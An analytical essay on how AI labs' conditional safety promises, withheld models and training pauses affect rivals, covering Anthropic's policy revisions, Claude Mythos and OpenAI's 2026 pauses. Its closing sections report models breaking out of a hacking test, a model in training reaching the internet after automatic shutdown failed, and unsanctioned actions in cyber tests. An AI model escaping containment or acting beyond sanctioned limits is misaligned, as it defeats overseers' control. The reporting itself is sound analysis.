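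Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another leading developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including that from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. But this exception was in a footnote, and in the summary at the front of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

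Google DeepMind added a broader condition to its framework in February 2025. It wrote that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own decision to adopt them might depend on whether other companies did. This is close to offering to stop if others stop, but Google DeepMind did not specify which companies, or how many, would have to act.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a more precise condition. OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Outsiders can check part of this because a released model is public. The last promise still allows OpenAI's safeguards to be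 only slightly stricter than a careless rival's.

Meta's threshold for stopping development depends on what its rivals have released. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" certain catastrophes. If a competitor has already released a model that enables the same catastrophe, Meta's model is no longer unique, so a rival's carelessness can reduce Meta's obligations without any change to the framework.

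Google DeepMind and OpenAI both adopted these conditions after Anthropic had widened its own, so they may have been following its example. They could equally well have been following METR's 2023 suggestion, or their lawyers could have thought of an exception unaided. Anthropic's better-known 2026 rewrite cannot have prompted these conditions, because it came after them.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

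Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, lists measures that the company plans to take whatever its competitors do, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Its recommendations for the whole industry include security strong enough to stop most state hackers from stealing a model, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

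Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. It now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. In stag hunt terms, Anthropic went from stopping unless its rivals go ahead to stopping if they stop too.

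An appendix describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour affects what Anthropic will do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to speed up AI research dramatically.

| Situation | What Anthropic has to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model or soon will, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
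| Competitors are careful | There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, with delays if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is "strong evidence" that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic about the same or less | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

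The first promise suits a leader that wants to use its lead for safety, since it would stop only while clearly ahead. The second is the closest to mutual restraint, but a single careless competitor near the frontier would release Anthropic from it. That competitor would also release Anthropic from the first promise, because Anthropic would no longer be clearly ahead. Neither promise therefore covers a close race with a careless lab, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. The third promise could spread cheap safeguards, but a long pause would rarely be cheap.

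Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, saw the appendix as a statement of intentions and didn't expect it to solve the coordination problem. He thought a stricter rule, such as pausing unless Anthropic had evidence that its competitors were careful, could have forced an expensive pause that nobody thought wise. Anthropic also promised more scrutiny when it uses competitors' risks to justify going ahead. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve such a decision.

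Anthropic has since revised the policy four times without changing the three promises. In April 2026 it added a statement that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic called this a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had prevented it from pausing. The statement addresses the criticism that Anthropic had decided never to pause unless its rivals did, but it does not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

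The definition of a highly capable model changed more. Version 3.0 defined it as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out two ways to cross the threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of progress would have to double for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement.

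Anthropic's threshold is crossed only if progress is twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest long stretch it has seen without that help. If progress without AI would have slowed from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3, and AI kept it at 9, the threshold would not be crossed, even though AI had doubled the pace (a factor of 3 every six months instead of every year). Anthropic set the threshold this way because it wants to detect AI research that keeps accelerating, and a steady pace might simply stay steady. But this means a competitor has to know both what happened and what Anthropic thinks would have happened without AI.

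*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a share filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but the filing doesn't identify the future models or give a date for them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic will "imminently" have a highly capable model, which its promise about being ahead requires.

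METR calculated from an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling required. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. According to Zinner, Anthropic said it redacted the report to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Competitors would need some of that information to judge whether Anthropic's condition applied.

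### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Anthropic argued mainly that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

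That is a good argument for an exception, but Anthropic already had one. Under the old policy, it could have waited to relax its safeguards until a careless competitor approached a threshold. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz similarly objects that Anthropic had presented its exception as an emergency measure, but is now willing to reach the thresholds first unless others commit to holding back.

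Anthropic's reply rests on the old promise's effect on the company itself. If Anthropic had announced that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have had to provide safeguards that it could not deliver without a pause, possibly of several years. Its staff therefore had a reason to find that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky thought this was distorting the company's risk assessments and its choice of safety projects. He accepted that keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the exception would not obviously have been wrong, but he wanted the staff to work towards goals they could reach.

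Anthropic also considered defining the safeguards for its higher levels so that they were easy to meet. This would have technically kept its promise, but Anthropic decided it would undermine the policy's intent. Williams and Freund similarly think that openly changing the policy was better than either a pause that left Anthropic behind or an exception that gave it a reason to understate the risk its models added.

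Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, it would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He thought some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity. Trailing labs respond the same way in the models of rivals catching up, but Karnofsky did not name the companies or give evidence about their plans. He also argued that the leader of a race can most credibly propose a draw, so falling behind could weaken Anthropic's case for regulation.

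The argument also assumes that Anthropic would remain more careful than the labs it is trying to stay ahead of. If it cuts its own safeguards to keep up with a careless competitor, it gives up some of the extra caution that justified keeping up. Its promise to maintain existing protections limits this problem for today's risks. For more advanced models, it has promised mainly research, monitoring and public reports, and it admits that these may not be enough.

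### The people who had relied on the promise

Critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic and its staff had described the old one. Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of the company, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not follow the Sirens. He also cited an earlier exchange in which someone complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had replied that the conditions were very clear and that this person could not have read the policy.

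Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were and never claimed that Anthropic wouldn't move them. The policy always allowed revisions, but Mowshowitz finds this defence unconvincing because Anthropic benefited from the impression that the lines were fixed and did little to correct it. People decided whether to work for or support the company partly on that basis. Mowshowitz also recalls that many people once thought Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, but it later pushed that frontier.

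Anthropic's staff gave differing answers. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that the change was a U-turn and said that stopping would not help anyone. Sam Bowman, a researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable politics would be by 2026. Karnofsky regretted that the original policy had seemed so much like a unilateral promise, but said he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

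Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded the most, saying that many of his colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024, and much of the first policy's text, had made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part. He also thought the policy had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety. Thomas supported the new version and had no reason to help the critics, so his admissions are strong evidence that they had not simply misread the first policy.

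It is harder to establish how many people relied on the promise. Some clearly doubted it. Habryka opened a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and the price had fallen to about zero by April 2026. Most of the known examples come from people who follow AI safety closely, and nobody has shown that a competing lab changed its plans because it expected Anthropic to stop.

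Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change before breaking the old rule, which he considers more honest than changing the rule just before a release. He still expects the reversal to make later agreements harder, between labs and with governments. He and Habryka objected when Thomas applied the word "committed" to the new policy, and Mowshowitz suggested "intending" as more accurate. Williams and Freund, who already thought a pause unlikely, worry more that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything like Anthropic's regular risk reports.

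### What a rival should infer

A competitor that never believed Anthropic would pause learns little from the change. One that did believe it should trust Anthropic less, though not lose all trust, because an honest company may also drop a promise that circumstances have made unwise. Suppose the competitor had thought there was a 70 percent chance that Anthropic was a reliable company, meaning one that keeps promises even when they are hard to keep. If a reliable company would drop its promise in 20 percent of cases like this, and a less reliable company in 80 percent, the competitor's estimate should fall to about 37 percent.

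But rivals are also more likely to believe that a company will not stop alone once it has admitted this publicly. A trailing lab that had hoped to catch up during an Anthropic pause has less reason to wait for one, and a lab that would have followed Anthropic's example has less reason to prepare for its own pause. The change doesn't show that Anthropic will never stop. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports a voluntary delay nine months after the change. Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, though six weeks may be too short to qualify.

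A believable conditional promise is more useful to a rival than an unconditional one that nobody believes. In both games above, a rival should respond to the conditional promise if it thinks the leader has more than a one-in-four chance of keeping it. In the stag hunt, it should ignore an unconditional promise if it thinks the leader has less than a one-in-three chance of keeping it, and in the prisoner's dilemma it should ignore one even if it is certain the leader will keep it. Even so, the old promise may have been useful inside Anthropic. Karnofsky credits it with making the company's filters against weapons-related requests much harder to evade, because staff in many departments treated the requirement as real.

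Anthropic's conditional promise is less useful to a rival than the one in the games, because the rival can't trigger it alone. Suppose four competitors are close to the frontier, and one is considering strict safeguards in the hope that Anthropic will match them. If it thinks each of the other three has an 80 percent chance of doing the same, the chance that all three will is about 51 percent. If Anthropic could obtain strong evidence of this in half of those cases, the condition would be met about 26 percent of the time. A competitor that trusted Anthropic completely would then put the chance of a match at 26 percent, barely above the 25 percent at which stopping is worthwhile. A competitor that gave Anthropic a 37 percent chance of keeping its word would put the chance of a match at about 9 percent.

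Better evidence would help even without more trust in Anthropic's character. If outside inspectors could always tell whether the other labs had adopted the safeguards, the overall probability would double in either case. Williams and Freund also suggest that Anthropic make more promises that do not depend on competitors, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability. Keeping these promises would take much less sacrifice than a pause, so a competitor would learn less from them about Anthropic's willingness to stop, but it would not have to wait for three other companies to act before finding out whether Anthropic had kept them.

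## Withheld models and how competitors responded

Competitors can only guess what Anthropic would do at a threshold it may not have reached. They learn more when a developer finishes a model, describes it and then declines to release it. A withheld model shows them that such a model can be built, whereas a paused training run might never have produced anything useful. It also leaves customers who would pay for the model with nobody to buy it from.

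Withholding a model can tempt rivals to build their own more than selling it would, because it leaves the market open. Suppose a rival would have to spend 50 to try to build a model with a new ability. A working model is worth 150 to a company that sells it alone, and 60 to each of two sellers. At first the rival gives itself a 30 percent chance of success, so the attempt has an expected value of 45 and it doesn't try. Once the leader has shown that the ability is real, the rival raises its estimate to 80 percent. If the leader is selling its model, the attempt is worth 48, still less than the 50 it would cost. If the leader is withholding it, the attempt is worth up to 120, though less if the rival expects the leader to start selling soon.

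Withholding also makes a model harder to copy, because rivals can't train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. The developer can still use the model internally, so withholding a release, unlike pausing training, doesn't have to slow its research. When Google limited outside access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in September 2026, thousands of its employees were already working with it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (2026).

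### GPT-2 and its replicators

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in a similar style for several paragraphs. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI published a paper and a version about a twelfth of the size, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam or abuse in bulk. It also called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure and hoped it would start a discussion among researchers.

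OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, cites a survey by Cornell researchers in which people gave the full model's output a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. The full model's output was therefore only slightly more credible than the August version's, and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

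Other researchers could build similar models from what OpenAI had published. In May 2019, three and a half months after the announcement, Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model of the same size that could write and detect fake news. Training the largest version took two weeks and cost about $25,000. They initially gave it only to researchers who applied.

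Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had trained his own copy of GPT-2 and would publish it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he changed his mind. He did not think GPT-2 was especially dangerous, but he expected somebody to build a dangerous system eventually and did not want to undermine the habit of caution before then. His model also proved weaker than OpenAI's. Leahy had followed OpenAI's example without accepting its estimate of the danger, but in 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a group that set out to build and publish models like GPT-2's successor.

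On 20 August OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied at Brown University, published one. They had used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. They argued that many others could do the same and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text.

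Larger organisations followed OpenAI's example unevenly. OpenAI credited the Allen Institute and Hugging Face with adopting staged releases. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 that summer and published the code but not the trained model. But Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2 in September, and Google published one in sizes up to 11 billion parameters in October. OpenAI seems to have persuaded some of the people it talked to directly, but too few to prevent the publication of models this large within a year.

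### The first Claude

Anthropic trained its first chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but did not release it or announce the decision to hold it back. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company wrote that it had chosen to use this first version for safety research because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six to nine months after Anthropic had trained Claude. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed.

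Google had also kept its chatbot LaMDA from general release, as its sister company DeepMind had done with Sparrow. ChatGPT's success ended this informal restraint within months, and Google announced its own public chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. OpenAI had released a chatbot and found a huge market, which was enough reason for rivals to follow even if they didn't think chatbots had become safer.

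Anthropic's secrecy may even have hastened the release of ChatGPT. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out after hearing rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If so, they feared a competitor without knowing that it was choosing to hold back. A rival that doesn't know a model is being withheld can mistake it for a product about to launch.

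In October 2023, CSET's *Decoding Intentions* presented Anthropic's delay as a costly signal, because the company gave up potential users while it waited. The paper contrasted this with the release of ChatGPT, which it said had pushed other companies to cut corners. Helen Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board. The *New York Times* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her that the paper was damaging at a time when US regulators were investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic analysis. OpenAI's leaders discussed whether she should leave the board, which was already divided over other matters.

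The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned five days later, and Toner left the board. The paper was one of several causes of the dispute, but Altman's reaction to it shows that a company can gain from a reputation for restraint at a rival's expense, and that this gain makes the restraint less convincing.

CSET's reading also depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose by delaying Claude. Few people in the spring of 2022 predicted ChatGPT's success, and even OpenAI presented it as a research preview. The delay looks very expensive in hindsight because ChatGPT took the market that Claude might have had, but a rival judging Anthropic's character should count only the loss Anthropic could have foreseen, which was much smaller.

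### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic wrote that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted defenders to repair important software before then. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

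Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic hoped to release models of the same class to the public once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable model.

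Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, was a launch partner, so it could examine the withheld model directly. Google also had some interest in the model's success because it had invested in Anthropic and sold access to the model through its cloud service. OpenAI was not a partner and had to rely more on what Anthropic published.

Anthropic made the general public wait nine weeks before releasing Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable runs on the same underlying model as the new and still restricted Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable passes risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model. Later in June, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Mythos and Fable. Anthropic took both offline but disputed the order, so this second withdrawal was not voluntary restraint.

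### OpenAI's response

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI offered vetted security specialists GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests about hacking. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described it as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. But OpenAI had already opened the access programme in February, as it pointed out in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It would also have struggled to train the model, test it and arrange access in a week. Anthropic's announcement may have affected the date or the publicity more than the plan.

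OpenAI's policy also differed from Anthropic's. OpenAI restricted only the version with fewer safeguards, and planned to give access to it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams who could prove who they were. It objected to deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves". It considered its existing safeguards good enough to release its ordinary models broadly, and expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for more powerful models.

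Three weeks later OpenAI repeated this arrangement with GPT-5.5. Tests suggested that the model was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, and a source said the version for defenders was about equal to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI could hardly have built a frontier model from scratch in the month after Anthropic's announcement, so it had probably already been working towards a similar ability.

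In June OpenAI also restricted an ordinary model, GPT-5.6, but at the government's request. Two White House offices asked it to give the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model comparable to Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

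Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but the government had just forced a rival's models off the market. According to The Information, Altman told staff that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users (Cybersecurity Dive). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted its restrictions by 8 July, though a White House official denied that OpenAI needed permission.

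The two-week restriction of GPT-5.6 is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI had come to share Anthropic's view of the danger. Anthropic may still have influenced the restriction indirectly, because Mythos had alarmed officials in Washington, who then pressured OpenAI. The same alarm had already hurt Anthropic's own products.

### Google's change of course

Google's first public response came at its cloud conference that spring, when Francis DeSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said customers should not expect a separate Gemini model for cybersecurity. He thought general models were already good enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*. But on 21 July, Google announced a cybersecurity model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Popa and Flynn (2026) explained in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that Google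 planned to give it only to governments and trusted partners because attackers could use the same abilities.

Quartz (2026) reported that CNBC saw the model as a chance for Google to gain ground on Anthropic. In September, Google opened its Fairwind Program, which gives approved organisations early access to its cyber models. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, counted more than 650 partners and argued that they needed time to secure their systems before attackers had similar tools. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks applicants' backgrounds and forbids them to share access.

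Google then began staging the release of its main models too. It gave Gemini 4 Argon to Fairwind members on 30 September and to paying users about two weeks later. On 28 October it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, initially available only to some cyber defenders. Carbon already ranked first on a general index of AI ability, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings* (2026). Thirteen days later Google opened it to subscribers, developers and businesses (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

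Google may have limited Carbon because it was imitating its competitors, because of the government, or because its own tests worried it. The form of the programme fits imitation, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both given security specialists early access months before Google did, and Google had been a partner in Anthropic's project. The change between April and July is weaker evidence of imitation than it looks, because DeSouza had ruled out building a specialised model but had not discussed whether to restrict a dangerous one.

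The government's influence is easier to see with Argon, because Google said when it limited the model that it was taking part in the government's voluntary process for access before release. President Trump had ordered agencies in June to set up such a process, with early access of up to 30 days. The two-week limits on Argon and Carbon would both fit within that period. Google released its first restricted cyber model after the government had acted against both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may also have been trying to avoid similar treatment.

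Google gave risk as its own reason for limiting Carbon's release. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reported that Google planned to collect feedback and refine the model's safeguards before a wider release. Carbon scored 88.2 percent on a test of finding flaws in real software with its guardrails off. Google also gave Carbon at first to a narrower group than the one that had received Argon, which went to Fairwind members generally. If Google had only been copying a rival's procedure or filling a period set by officials, it would have had less reason to tighten access for a model with stronger cyber skills.

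Google's restrictions most likely had several causes. It probably borrowed the form of its restricted release from competitors, and the government had made a short delay before release normal. Google's own risk assessment best explains why it restricted one model more than another. Without Google's internal documents, outsiders can't tell whether it would have restricted Carbon if Anthropic had put Mythos on sale in April.

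A two-week delay also matters more than it used to. Argon and Carbon launched only 28 days apart, so the public waited for about half the time that Argon was Google's newest frontier model. Google kept using both models internally, though. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reported an introductory price that would double on 1 December. Google was trying to win customers quickly and would probably not have accepted a long delay without a stronger reason.

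### Time to a comparable model

| Withheld model | Time until its developer's public release | First comparable rival | Time until that rival appeared | Whether the rival restricted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Almost nine months | Grover | Three and a half months | At first |
| First Claude | About a year after training | ChatGPT | Six to nine months after training | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Nine weeks, as Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | One month | Only the version with fewer safeguards |

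These periods don't all start at the same point. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so OpenAI was more than a month behind. Counting from when Anthropic disclosed the delay would make the lag for the first Claude negative, because ChatGPT was already available. "Comparable" is also a loose term, since Grover specialised in news and Mythos still scored narrowly higher than its OpenAI rival on one major test.

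Google took longer than OpenAI to respond. Its cyber model came in September, almost five months after Anthropic's announcement, and Google restricted it to Fairwind partners. SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reported that the model scored 86.2 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, beating Claude Mythos. A single test can't show that the two models were equally capable overall.

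These differences depended on how far along competitors already were, rather than on the cost of building a model. Copying GPT-2 cost tens of thousands of dollars but took researchers months, while OpenAI caught up with a far more expensive model in weeks. OpenAI was already working toward a similar model, whereas the people who copied GPT-2 had to start from OpenAI's paper. Withholding a model from the public therefore gains little time if a competitor is close to finishing its own.

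Chinese developers had less contact with these arrangements. None of the eleven launch partners in Project Glasswing was Chinese, and the order of June 2026 would have shut out Chinese users in any case. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 suggests how Chinese developers might respond to a withheld model. R1 was roughly as good at reasoning as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had first previewed four months earlier, and DeepSeek let anyone download its weights. If a Chinese company did the same with a model like Mythos, no one could limit that model to defenders afterwards, and the release would end the lead that Anthropic gave its partners.

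### The charge of publicity

Critics often suspect that developers withhold models for publicity, because calling a product too powerful to sell attracts attention. In 2019 Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping GPT-2 and spreading fear while making its results harder to reproduce. OpenAI had briefed journalists before the announcement, and the wide misuse it had feared did not appear during the staged release. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI five months after the announcement, though the investment may have had little to do with GPT-2.

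OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 and eventually gave it away. It also published studies that made the model look less alarming, including the survey in which the full version barely improved on the previous one. It therefore seems more likely that OpenAI overestimated the danger, and perhaps enjoyed the attention, than that it made the danger up.

The charge that developers withhold models for publicity is weakest for the first Claude, because Anthropic didn't announce at the time that it was holding the model back. It did benefit later by describing the delay in the same month that it began selling Claude. Anthropic was also a young company with no established product, so some of the delay might have happened anyway. Outsiders must rely mostly on Anthropic's own account of why it waited.

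Anthropic had much more to gain from publicity about Mythos. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic's 244-page description of Mythos was the first it had published for a model not on general sale. The launch partners included some of the world's largest potential customers, who would pay once their free credits ran out. When Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks later, it charged twice as much as it did for its Opus models.

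But there is strong evidence that the model's abilities were real. The maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg repaired the flaws it had found. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and announced access for about 150 more organisations. Anthropic compiled the total number of flaws itself, but its partners had their own software to protect and little reason to search for flaws just to help Anthropic advertise.

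The flaws do not prove that Anthropic had to withhold the model from everyone else. OpenAI thought safeguards were enough for its ordinary models, and Anthropic adopted a similar solution with Fable 5. The companies disagreed more about how soon safeguards would be good enough than about whether such a model could do harm. A rival would also need to know whether Anthropic had enough chips to serve many more customers before treating the nine-week delay as proof of caution.

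## How outsiders judge whether a pause is real: OpenAI in August and September 2026

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, competitors could see that it was not on sale, and one of them could test it. OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 took place inside its own data centres, so nearly everything competitors knew about the pauses came from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

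The August pause followed the July intrusion at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking skills while running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let this work resume case by case. On 7 August it decided that the unreleased Astra might have critical cyber-attack ability, and it extended its monitoring.

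On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and much of the work on Astra was waiting for more secure systems.

OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense and gave no dates for it, but ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company "would pause" some training. If the pause had ended before OpenAI announced it, no competitor could have responded while it lasted. The hold on the largest run and the halt to much of the Astra work were still in force.

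The September pause began with a smaller incident. On 20 September a model in training, which should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, reached the public internet and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff halted the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

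IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI says the whole pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. If it decided on the wider pause on 25 September, as the Associated Press reported, most of the work stopped for only about six days.

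| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face intrusion and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | A model in training reached the internet |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and the largest planned run, with no end date | Training, testing and internal tool use of the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, tests, and Astra work that met the new security standard | ChatGPT and the public service for developers |
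| Condition for restarting | For the largest run, more evidence that models behave as intended | A confirmed repair and further attempts to break the system |
| Stated cost | "Great cost and delays", and monitoring that adds about 20 percent to the computing it covers | No figure, but OpenAI abandoned the affected run |

The exemption for ChatGPT in September comes from 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper.

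Monitoring takes about 20 extra chips for every 100 that run monitored models, and none for other computing. OpenAI keeps using these extra chips after training restarts, which is better evidence of a lasting change than a two-week pause. But a company that cared only about its reputation might do the same monitoring to avoid another public intrusion.

OpenAI set no numerical threshold for either of its conditions for restarting, and it let no outsider help decide whether it had met them. Competitors therefore couldn't predict when training would resume, and they didn't find out promptly when it did. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported on 23 October that OpenAI had restarted on 1 October. A competitor that had stopped in September and was waiting for news of a restart would have stayed idle 22 days longer than OpenAI.

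### Five explanations for the pauses

If OpenAI stopped mainly because it was worried, one would expect alarm among its staff, a halt that went further than it had to, and changes that outlasted the pause. There was some evidence of each. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, on "real concern internally" among researchers, but he does not work at OpenAI, so this is second-hand. The same article gives better evidence that the danger was real, reporting that the UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

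OpenAI also changed how it trains models. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described training without live internet access and a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, a person had needed hours to stop one run. These changes would be hard to explain if the pause had been only for show, although the description of them comes from OpenAI itself.

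A company could also stop a run that was going badly and give safety as the reason. Records of the run's progress would show whether this had happened, and the quality of the models that came out of the paused work offers some evidence. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was clearly not a failure, but that doesn't show how the other paused models were doing or whether smaller runs had given OpenAI doubts about the large one.

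The September pause fits this explanation a little better, because OpenAI abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment training, as a company with a disappointing model would have done. But 北京商报 reported that the reward system in the abandoned run would already have penalised such an escape, so OpenAI could have continued the run and hoped that training would correct the behaviour. Discarding the run was the more cautious choice if the model was otherwise good, and only OpenAI knew whether it was.

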